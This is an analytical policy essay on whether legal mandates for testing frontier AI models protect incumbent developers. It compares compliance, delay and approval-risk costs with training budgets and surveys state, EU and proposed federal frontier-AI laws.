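# Replies to the claim that AI testing mandates entrench incumbents

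## What does the claim say, and what do testing mandates require?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train most of them. Governments worry that such a model could attack computer networks, escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers check for these abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. A testing mandate legally requires developers to run these tests or let someone else run them. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models since 2025, and members of Congress introduced several competing bills in 2026.

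Critics of AI testing mandates say they protect incumbents, the companies already selling models at or near the frontier, against entrants, the companies still trying to get there, because incumbents can easily absorb compliance costs that an entrant may not survive. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative in October 2026, says, "Onerous regulations will strangle new companies in the cradle". The article attacks an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged companies and government to "pace the frontier" and to embed outside evaluators permanently in the leading laboratories. It also accuses Anthropic of wanting a cartel, since Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk to each other about safety. That accusation has little bearing on a law that only requires tests, because firms can comply without talking to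 each other.

### The argument in four premises

Critics seldom lay the argument out step by step. Its strongest form has four premises, and defenders of mandates have an answer to each.

1. Testing imposes a large fixed compliance cost, that is, a cost of obeying the rule that does not shrink with the size of the firm. Defenders answer that testing is cheap next to the cost of training a frontier model.
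2. The cost falls on firms that could challenge the leaders. Defenders answer that the duties reach only firms that are already large.
3. Those firms would otherwise enter. Defenders point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the frontier at low cost, and infer that newcomers arrive anyway.
4. No redesign of the mandate removes the problem. Defenders answer that exemptions, subsidies or publicly funded testing could remove most of it.

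If the cost is large, falls on challengers and keeps them out, the mandate entrenches incumbents. But a legislature could exempt small firms or pay for their tests, so the argument needs the premise about redesign to count against having any mandate. The American Conservative takes that premise for granted. Even a reader who accepts all four premises still has to weigh the lost competition against whatever harm the testing prevents.

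Suppose compliance costs every developer 2 million dollars a year (an invented figure). A firm with 10 million dollars of revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, and a firm with 10 billion would spend 0.02 percent. If both firms face the same cost, whatever it is, the small firm spends a thousand times more as a share of revenue. Most of the laws described below would exempt a firm that small from their heavier duties, which is why the dispute over which firms the laws cover matters so much.

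Entry depends on expected profit, though, and not directly on compliance cost as a share of revenue. A firm enters if the earnings it expects from a competitive model, *V*, exceed the cost of building and selling that model, *K*, plus the compliance cost, *F*. The mandate therefore changes the decision only where *V* lies between *K* and *K* + *F*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *K* is 500 million dollars and *F* is 2 million. A firm that expects to earn 600 million enters with or without the mandate, and one that expects 400 million stays out either way. The mandate deters only a firm that expects to earn between 500 and 502 million. The critic can reply that many entrants cannot borrow freely and must pay for tests out of the cash they have, in which case the 20 percent matters again. The critic can also argue that *F* is much bigger than the testing bill, because it should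 include delay and legal risk.

An incumbent may even welcome a cost that it has to pay itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in a short 1983 paper, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A dominant firm gains from a measure that raises every firm's costs if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Say a new standard adds 1 dollar per unit to the big firm's costs and 5 dollars to its rivals', and the market price goes up by 3 dollars. The big firm makes 2 dollars more on every unit it still sells. This can work without any rival going bankrupt, unlike predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss in the hope that its rivals leave the market.

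The theory fits AI testing less closely than critics tend to assume. A one-off testing cost per model does not raise the cost of serving another customer, so it gives existing rivals little reason to raise their prices. It affects competition by reducing the number of rivals or the number of models they release. The theory also shows only that an incumbent *could* profit from a mandate, not that any AI company supported one for that reason.

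### Entrenchment and capture

Entrenchment is the effect of making an incumbent's position harder to challenge, whether or not anyone intended it. Critics often confuse it with regulatory capture, the process by which a regulated industry steers rules or regulators towards its own interests and away from the public's.

A testing mandate can entrench incumbents without regulatory capture. A legislature could refuse to meet with lobbyists and write the rule purely for public safety, and the rule could still burden small firms more because complying with it has a fixed cost. Capture can also happen without entrenchment. If big developers persuaded a regulator to accept a two-page checklist from everyone in place of real tests, the public would lose protection, but newcomers would be no worse placed than before.

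When Illinois lawmakers amended their frontier AI bill, some of the changes responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, The X Radio reported. Those changes clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. An incumbent therefore helped shape a rule that will apply to it, which is consistent with both the early stages of capture and ordinary consultation. Protecting trade secrets helps a newcomer that has them as much as it helps Anthropic.

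The American Conservative article makes claims about both process and effect without distinguishing them, though proving one would not prove the other. Its complaint that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gets part of its funding from a body whose co-founder now works at Anthropic is about process. The line about the cradle is about effect, but the article doesn't estimate what the burdens would cost a newcomer.

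Early advocates of regulation conceded both dangers. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made one of the first detailed cases for binding rules, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and think tanks. They warned that a regulator short of expertise is prone to capture, and that even with enough expertise "regulation can increase the power of incumbents". They wanted the rules designed to actively combat this, and asked governments to keep burdens low, above all for developers with fewer resources. These advocates and today's critics agree that the risk exists but disagree about whether the design of the rules can deal with it.

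### Publishing, examination and permission

The cost of a mandate depends heavily on what it makes a developer do, and the laws in this debate impose three kinds of duty. A publication duty requires the developer to publish its plan for handling severe risks, usually with a summary of its test results. An examination duty goes further and requires tests of the model or an audit of the company. A permission duty bars the developer from releasing the model until an authority agrees. Anderljung and colleagues arranged their options on a similar scale, from voluntary certification through enforceable standards to licences, and thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate.

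| Law or proposal | Status, November 2026 | Publication | Examination | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Only what the developer's own plan promises | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Effective January 2027 | Yes | No outside audit | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Effective January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yes | Yearly outside audit of compliance | No |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | In force | Mainly documents for the regulator | Developer must test the model | No |
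| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yes | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the biggest firms | No, but emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Yes | Tests and outside review | No, but a court can halt a model |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in the House | Information goes to a government agency | Government review | Yes, with a time limit |

California's SB 53 is mainly a publication law, with some testing requirements. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, how it assesses models against that threshold and what it does about the results. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside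 evaluators took part. The law prescribes no particular test and sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require companies to hire evaluators. A company must describe its approach to using third parties, but on a plain reading it could report that none took part. However, a company that promises thorough tests in its framework must carry them out, so each developer partly sets its own testing requirements.

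California deliberately chose disclosure. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed a shift in later state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a choice of disclosure over controls or limits on capability.

New York's RAISE Act belongs in the same group. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes it as incident reporting plus an oversight office. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the duties all three states share: a published framework, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New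 York requires an independent audit.

From January 2028, Illinois requires a yearly audit under SB 315. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an entry in a database of technology laws, classifies the bill as a "testing requirement", which is misleading because the auditor examines the company. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls, and the report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier safety but, as the article describes the duty, does not have to test any models. The work is closer to a financial audit than a crash test, and its cost probably is too.

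The EU AI Act comes closer to a literal testing mandate. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the largest ones, to evaluate those models and to document adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. Developers may do this themselves and need no approval before release. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in hiring or medical devices, and Dunne notes that manufacturers of these systems can also often declare their own products compliant. Dunne finds the Great American AI Act, a US draft from June 2026, more onerous than the high-risk rules because it requires an independent assessor.

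That draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 and the most developed of the federal proposals. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that accumulate with size. All frontier developers publish a report with each new model. Large ones also publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which has a much more demanding job than an auditor because it must judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts safeguards as good enough if they leave the model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Reasonable experts could disagree widely about whether a model meets that standard. Developers still don't need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of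 Commerce can suspend it afterwards on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, for 90 days at a time under a final order.

Anthropic's own draft bill is similar. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks and to let registered outside evaluators regularly review both the companies and their models. The government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

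The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, contains the clearest duty to get permission before release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 instead sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

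Other proposals are less central to the debate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The blocking power amounts to a duty to get permission only if developers have to wait for an answer before they release a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the means to shut their systems down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which is hardly a testing mandate. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes well beyond requiring permission, since it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, pointed out that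 none of the mandatory federal proposals had become law as of late November 2026.

So several of the "testing mandates" in this debate are disclosure laws, and a cost estimate for one kind of duty is weak evidence about the cost of another. The cost of a two-month government review can't be inferred from the cost of SB 53's paperwork, or the reverse. Disclosure laws can also favor incumbents. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature observed that the major developers had already adopted published safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Those companies had already published much of what the law requires, while a newcomer that crosses the threshold has to write it from scratch.

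## How large are testing costs next to frontier training budgets?

Defenders of testing mandates argue that the fixed cost is not prohibitive, because a company that can pay to build a frontier model can also pay to test it. One way to check this is to divide the yearly cost of testing, *T*, by the cost of developing the model, *D*, assuming the company develops one frontier model a year. Testing is unlikely to decide who enters the market if the ratio is half a percent, but the critics could be right if it is 50 percent.

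Testing costs and training budgets are both hard to determine because developers seldom publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what the company keeps private for commercial reasons. Outsiders therefore have to estimate a model's cost from the chips and staff used to develop it.

### What it costs to develop a frontier model

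Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated what companies spent on the largest models released up to the end of 2023. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. A company can reuse its chips after a training run, so they charged the run only for the value that the chips lost while it lasted. They assumed that a chip loses about 28 percent of its value in a year as better chips come out, which gives this approximation:

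cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the initial yearly rate of loss, which is slightly above 28 percent because the loss slows as the value falls. In an invented example, 10,000 chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost 300 million dollars to buy, but a 90-day run would use up only about 24 million dollars of their value. Cottier and colleagues then added electricity costs.

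By this method, the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost 40 million dollars, and that of Google's Gemini Ultra cost 30 million. Costs at the frontier had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. If that continued, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about 1 billion dollars by the start of 2027. That projection is imprecise, since growth from GPT-4's cost at the two ends of the interval gives anything from 0.6 billion to 2.3 billion. In a 2024 interview that the paper cites, Amodei expected companies to spend close to 1 billion dollars on a single run that year, and up to 10 billion within the next two years. Neither forecast shows what companies actually spent in 2025 and 2026.

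The final run is also only part of what a model costs. Experiments and failed attempts come before it, and fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further for particular uses, comes after. Cottier and colleagues estimated that these bring the total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Across the four models that the team studied in this way, pay for researchers and engineers, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost, hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent.

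The hardware cost for all of GPT-4's development was 90 million dollars. If hardware was between 47 and 64 percent of the total, developing GPT-4 cost roughly 140 to 190 million dollars, and the final training run made up less than a third of that. The total excludes the data-centre building and the cost of acquiring training data.

A newcomer has to raise cash, though, and may care more about up-front prices. Buying the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated 800 million dollars. If testing costs 5 million dollars a year, that is 12.5 percent of the cost of GPT-4's final run, about 3 percent of the cost of its whole development and 0.6 percent of the price of the hardware. A defender of testing mandates could cite 0.6 percent and a critic 12.5 percent for the same model, and both figures would be correct. The cost of whole development is the fairest comparison, because every final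 run depends on earlier work and a company that buys chips still owns them afterwards.

### What it costs to test one

Researchers have studied testing costs much less than training costs. In a talk of a few minutes, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". This is an informed guess without a breakdown, and it covers finding out what new models can do, not meeting one company's legal duties. Checking it would require pricing each part of a testing programme, and most of those prices are hard to find.

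Automated benchmarks are the cheap part of testing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) through standard tests, reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or just under $2 each. Those runs cover ordinary work such as coding and customer service. An agent trying to break into a defended computer network may need hours for one attempt, and someone has to build the network first. There is no widely cited price per attempt for that kind of test.

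Expert red-teaming has no standard price either. The developer pays specialists, such as virologists or professional hackers, to try to get dangerous help from the model, and the cost depends on their day rates and how long they spend trying.

A human uplift trial tests whether people do better at a dangerous task with an AI model than without it. Anthropic ran one on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contractors supplied the participants, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

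Paying twenty participants 1,000 dollars a day (an invented rate) for two days would cost 40,000 dollars. Preparation and grading might well cost more, but the total still looks closer to 100,000 dollars than to 1 million. A trial in which people do real laboratory work would cost far more. The Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trials for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, so in mid-2025 a law requiring one would probably have added a cost for most incumbents too.

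Salaries are the main expense with outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Cottier and colleagues put the median yearly cost of an AI researcher or engineer at 330,000 dollars, so six would cost about 2 million dollars a year.

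Anthropic apparently doesn't pay those salaries. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In August 2026 METR announced it had raised commitments of around 71 million dollars in six months. That money supports a whole research programme, so the total doesn't show what it costs to test one company's models. But this funding means a developer can get an outside evaluation for little more than the cost of hosting the evaluators. A newcomer can't count on the same arrangement, because METR has limited staff and will presumably send them where it thinks the risk is greatest.

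Finally, the developer needs its own staff to run the tests, interpret the results and write the reports. The table shows one way a programme could cost 5 million dollars a year. The salaries and the cost of the benchmark suite come from published figures, and the other assumptions are invented.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | The leaderboard's full set of runs, two and a half times over | 0.1 |
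| Agent tasks | 10,000 attempts at 100 dollars each | 1.0 |
| Expert red-teaming | 20 specialists for 20 days at 1,500 dollars a day | 0.6 |
| Human uplift trials | Three trials at 100,000 dollars each | 0.3 |
| Outside evaluators | Three people at 330,000 dollars each | 1.0 |
| Own staff and reporting | Six people at 330,000 dollars each | 2.0 |
| Total | | 5.0 |

Staff pay accounts for nearly four-fifths of the cost. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent range for pay of $210,000 to $690,000, and at the top of that range the programme would cost about $8 million. The cost also depends on which law applies. A developer could comply with California's SB 53 for much less, while the EU AI Act would require more of the items on the list.

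### The ratio for expensive and cheap training

The next table compares the $5 million testing programme with three training runs. The last column assumes that a model's full development costs four times as much as its final training run, which is roughly what the estimates for GPT-4 imply.

| Cost of the final run | Testing as a share of the run | Testing as a share of whole development |
|---|---|---|
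| 1 billion dollars | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 million dollars | 5% | 1.3% |
| 5.6 million dollars | 89% | 22% |

The reply holds for the billion-dollar run, because testing would come to only 5 percent of the run's cost even if it were ten times as expensive. It also holds for the 100-million-dollar run, but by a smaller margin, since the same increase would bring testing to half the run's cost.

The reply that testing costs little next to training fails for a model that costs 5.6 million dollars to train, the figure DeepSeek gave for V3. Testing would add 89 percent to that figure. This percentage is too high because the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but even 22 percent is a serious cost. With testing, a company that develops a model for 22 million dollars has to expect earnings of 27 million to break even, while the break-even point for a company with a billion-dollar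 training run barely changes.

Testing costs depend on what the model can do and what the law requires, so they don't fall when training gets cheaper. A virologist charges the same day rate however much the developer spent on chips. This is a problem for defenders of mandates, because a firm that trains cheaply is well placed to undercut the incumbents, yet testing takes up a larger share of its budget. A defender who cites DeepSeek as proof that newcomers can reach the frontier on a small budget also can't assume that every frontier run costs a billion dollars.

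A law might exempt such a firm, in which case the third row would apply to no one. The whole table may also overstate what a mandate costs, because a careful developer would do some of this testing anyway, and only the extra work counts as a cost of the mandate. For Anthropic, which already runs uplift trials and hosts evaluators, the extra cost may be close to zero.

However, that helps the defenders less than it seems to, because a newcomer that would otherwise skip the tests has to pay the full 5 million. The same duty can therefore cost the newcomer millions and the incumbent almost nothing. Defenders can correctly reply that the law is meant to change the behaviour of companies that weren't testing, but the newcomer still pays more. The testing bill also leaves out delay and legal risk, each of which could cost more than the tests.

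### Could testing costs catch up?

The 5 million dollar figure is for one point in time, and parts of it could grow quickly. The cost of running agent tests is the number of tasks times the attempts per task times the cost per attempt. As agents become able to work for longer, testers need longer tasks to find their limits, so each attempt uses more computation.

Testers also have to repeat each task, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent succeeds half the time, ten attempts give an estimate of its success rate with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Cutting that to 5 points takes 100 attempts, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts.

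Rare behaviour takes more attempts to catch. If an agent does something dangerous in 1 percent of attempts, a tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so in 0.1 percent, the tester needs about 3,000. For a single task, 3,000 attempts cost about 5,500 dollars at the leaderboard's price of just under 2 dollars each. At 1,000 dollars each, they cost 3 million dollars, more than half the cost of the illustrative programme.

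Cottier pointed to another source of rising costs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of steps before answering, do better when they use more computation. A tester who spends only $10 per attempt may therefore miss a capability that an attacker could get by spending $1,000. The amount to spend before concluding that a model can't do something is partly a matter of judgement, and a cautious regulator could set it high.

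However, Cottier said in the same talk that the price of running a model at a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, though he doubted that anyone could count on such rates continuing. Falling prices help a fast follower, a developer that matches frontier capabilities some months after they first appear. If it needs the same tests a year after the leader did, a ninefold fall cuts the 1.1 million dollars for benchmarks and agent tasks to about 120,000. The experts and staff cost as much as before, so the programme still comes to 4 million dollars, or 72 percent of a 5.6 million dollar run. Software that took over some of the staff's work would reduce the total further.

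For the leaders, the ratio rises only if testing costs grow faster than training costs. Cottier gave no growth rate for testing, so the two rates used here are illustrative. Assuming a starting ratio of 0.5 percent and training costs that keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the ratio would fall to 0.3 percent after three years if testing costs doubled every year, and rise to 2.3 percent if they quadrupled every year. The reply holds for billion-dollar runs in both cases, but it has no such margin for a firm whose whole advantage is low training costs.

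### Anthropic's billion dollars for evaluation

The American Conservative reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years for evaluation. That would be 200 million dollars a year, which is 40 times the illustrative 5 million dollar programme and 20 percent of a billion-dollar training run. If testing costs that much, the defenders' first reply is harder to defend even for the largest developers.

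Anthropic confirmed in its October update that Accenture is one of its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The magazine described the sum differently from Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), in which the two companies "each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity" over five years. That figure is an expected investment by each company, not a contract price. Anthropic has said it will fund the work directly, so some of its money will reach Accenture as payment, but the amount can't be determined from the announced sum.

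The work goes well beyond dangerous-capability evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate and red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends). Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them, talk to employees and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. No law now in force in the United States requires anything like that.

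Some of the capacity may end up serving other companies. Anthropic and Accenture plan to work with other evaluators and AI developers in similar ways, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. If Faculty trains several hundred evaluators and builds reusable tests, a newcomer might later hire them for less than the cost of assembling its own team. Faculty could equally charge prices that only the largest developers can pay.

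Testing arrangements can also be much smaller. CNA reported in October that SecureBio was reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At that point, every evaluator partnership except METR's was at an early stage, with narrower access. So Anthropic had announced the billion dollars before settling much of what its evaluators would do.

The sum is even harder to treat as a market price because each company pays the other. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate, The Straits Times reported. A law that adopted this standard would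 probably rule out Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator. It would also leave developers with fewer firms to choose from, which could raise prices for everyone.

So the billion dollars is poor evidence of what a testing mandate costs today. Critics have better grounds to worry about it as a precedent. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and a regulator could copy what the leading companies already do. A newcomer with a $100 million training run can't spend $200 million a year on evaluators. Anthropic has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, which could make a newcomer's share small. But as Stanciuc noted, neither source exists yet.

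## Do delay and legal risk weigh more than the testing bill?

Critics can accept the illustrative figure above, that testing costs about 5 million dollars a year, and still argue that a mandate keeps newcomers out. Their best reply is that the bill for the tests is the smallest part of the burden. A company may also have to wait for the results, guess what a regulator will accept, and risk being unable to release its model at all. Cheaper tests wouldn't necessarily reduce the delay or the uncertainty.

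The answer depends largely on the law. Of the laws and bills described earlier, only the American AI Security Act would clearly make a developer wait for a government review before release, and that wait could last up to 60 days.

### Waiting for results

Delay matters because no model stays the best for long. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. A four-week test would take up 57 percent of that time, and a 60-day review would outlast it. Dario Amodei called a six-week delay at Anthropic "very substantial" in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

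However, the 57 percent applies only to a company that waits alone. If its rival waits just as long, the gap between their releases doesn't change, and the leader still gets its seven weeks. In the table below, an entrant finishes its model three weeks before an incumbent.

| Who waits | Entrant releases | Incumbent releases | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 0 | Week 3 | Entrant, by 3 weeks |
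| Both, for four weeks | Week 4 | Week 7 | Entrant, by 3 weeks |
| Entrant for eight weeks, incumbent for four | Week 8 | Week 7 | Incumbent, by 1 week |
| Only the incumbent, for four weeks | Week 0 | Week 7 | Entrant, by 7 weeks |

If every firm waits equally long, their order doesn't change, but the same rules can make some firms wait longer than others. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for a US agency that would approve frontier models before release, concedes that firms with many products are likely to get approval faster and with less evidence. A first-time applicant could easily end up in the third row.

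A delay of the same length can hurt an entrant more than an incumbent. The incumbent keeps selling its current models while the next one is under review, but an entrant with no other product spends money without earning any. If the entrant spends 5 million dollars a week on staff and computing (an invented figure), a four-week wait costs it 20 million, four times the cost of the yearly testing programme, and a 60-day wait costs about 43 million. If it had 30 million left when it finished training, it would survive the four weeks but would need more money from investors to survive the 60 days.

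In the entry example from the first section, a company could build and sell a competitive model for 500 million dollars. Adding 5 million for tests and 20 million for a four-week wait would deter only companies that expect to earn between 500 and 525 million. An investor who expected earnings of 600 million would still have good reason to pay for the wait. So a wait of known length mostly threatens companies that can't raise money against their prospects. Some newcomers have had no trouble raising money. *Certified Safe* mentions xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which investors valued at 24 billion dollars in May 2024.

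The length of tests varies widely. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, but that some testers had less than a week with o3, a later model. OpenAI was still refining GPT-4 during those six months, so not all of that time was delay. Companies can cut a voluntary test short when a rival is about to release something, which they couldn't do with a waiting period fixed by law.

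Drug regulation offers evidence for both sides. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, the same maximum that the American AI Security Act would set for models. Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, so a critic can reasonably doubt that a 60-day limit for models would last. But the agency's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, although it was approving many more of them. Experiments on AI models also run much faster than clinical trials once somebody has designed them. Still, an 11-month review would be far too slow for an industry where the median lead lasts seven weeks.

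*Certified Safe* sorts the problems with approval rules by how hard they seem to solve. It calls the burden on small and entering firms a "shallow" challenge, because the government could subsidise them and help them more with the process. It calls regulatory overhead, the time and cost that approval adds for everyone, a "deep" one, because no lead in the industry lasts longer than a year and faster reviews may be less reliable. These two problems overlap more than the classification suggests, because a subsidy can pay for an entrant's tests and even its idle staff but can't shorten its wait for approval.

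### Not knowing what will pass

A company can plan for a wait that it knows will last four weeks, but it may not know how long the wait will last. The Federal Aviation Administration can tell a rocket company that the expected number of casualties from certain launch hazards must not exceed 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, because the industry has little experience of large-scale harm. *Certified Safe* suggests that the most threatening problem for approval rules may be how to write a list of requirements that together show a model is ready for release. The FRONTIER Act's standard, that a model's expected benefits must exceed its catastrophic risk, leaves at least as much to judgement.

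Uncertainty hurts an entrant more than the average delay implies. Suppose each round of tests takes four weeks, and after each round there is a probability *p* that the company must fix something and start again. Not counting the time for repairs, the expected wait is 4 ÷ (1 − *p*) weeks, which is 5.3 weeks if *p* is 25 percent and 8 weeks if it is 50 percent. An entrant with enough money for only two rounds runs out if it needs a third. The probability of that is *p*², or 6 percent when *p* is 25 percent and 25 percent when *p* is 50 percent. The higher value of *p* therefore adds less than three weeks to the average wait but quadruples the entrant's risk of running out of money, while an incumbent that needs a third round only loses time.

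In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules, such as a prescribed test protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Rules give developers more certainty but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave a company unsure whether it has complied. Since many safety practices are still new, they would accept a good deal of uncertainty by starting mostly with principles, then add rules as regulators learn.

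Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, including that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. They point out that only a handful of companies develop frontier systems, naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that these have millions of customers and market values in the billions. That is convincing for those three, but not for an entrant that has just reached the frontier and has no customers yet, which is the kind of company the critics are worried about.

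Schuett and colleagues allow for that objection, accepting that more specific rules might be preferable if someone successfully disputes one of their assumptions or if legal certainty is a key policy aim. They also think that some duties, such as which facts to report about a model, could already be set as specific rules. A legislature that cared about market entry would therefore have a reason to move towards rules sooner than they propose, but it would have to accept that some of those rules will become outdated.

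### The chance of a blocked release

An incumbent has now asked for authorities to have the power to stop models altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for AI legislation, including mandatory testing and auditing. Government agencies or authorised third parties would carry out the tests. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities could then halt the training, internal use and general release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society, provided they follow clear procedures. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also describe a power to block unsafe models. Under another of the five principles, the authorities could block a model that reaches a certain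 level of capability without matching safeguards.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next generation. He wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves in a loop without human involvement, which is a separate aim from testing. As Mynavi News describes it, the wait wouldn't stop a company from selling the model, so adding those 60 to 90 days to the time for tests would overstate how long a mandate keeps a product off the market.

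Anthropic has proposed three versions of the blocking power within six months. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse a release, but only because of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that could accelerate those dangers. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company's October draft bill was much narrower. It let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge for a suspension only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*. The November essay is broader than the draft bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on X that Anthropic has supported only one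 federal bill, which Common Dreams identifies as the October draft. Supporting only the narrowest version would be an odd choice for a company that wanted a blocking power to hold back its rivals.

Even a small chance of a block can cost more than the tests. Take the company that expects to earn 600 million dollars from a model that costs 500 million. Each percentage point of risk that the authorities will block the model for good takes 6 million off its expected earnings, which is more than a year of testing. Once it has also budgeted 25 million for tests and a four-week wait, it should enter only if the risk is below 12.5 percent:

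(1 − *q*) × 600 > 525, so *q* < 0.125

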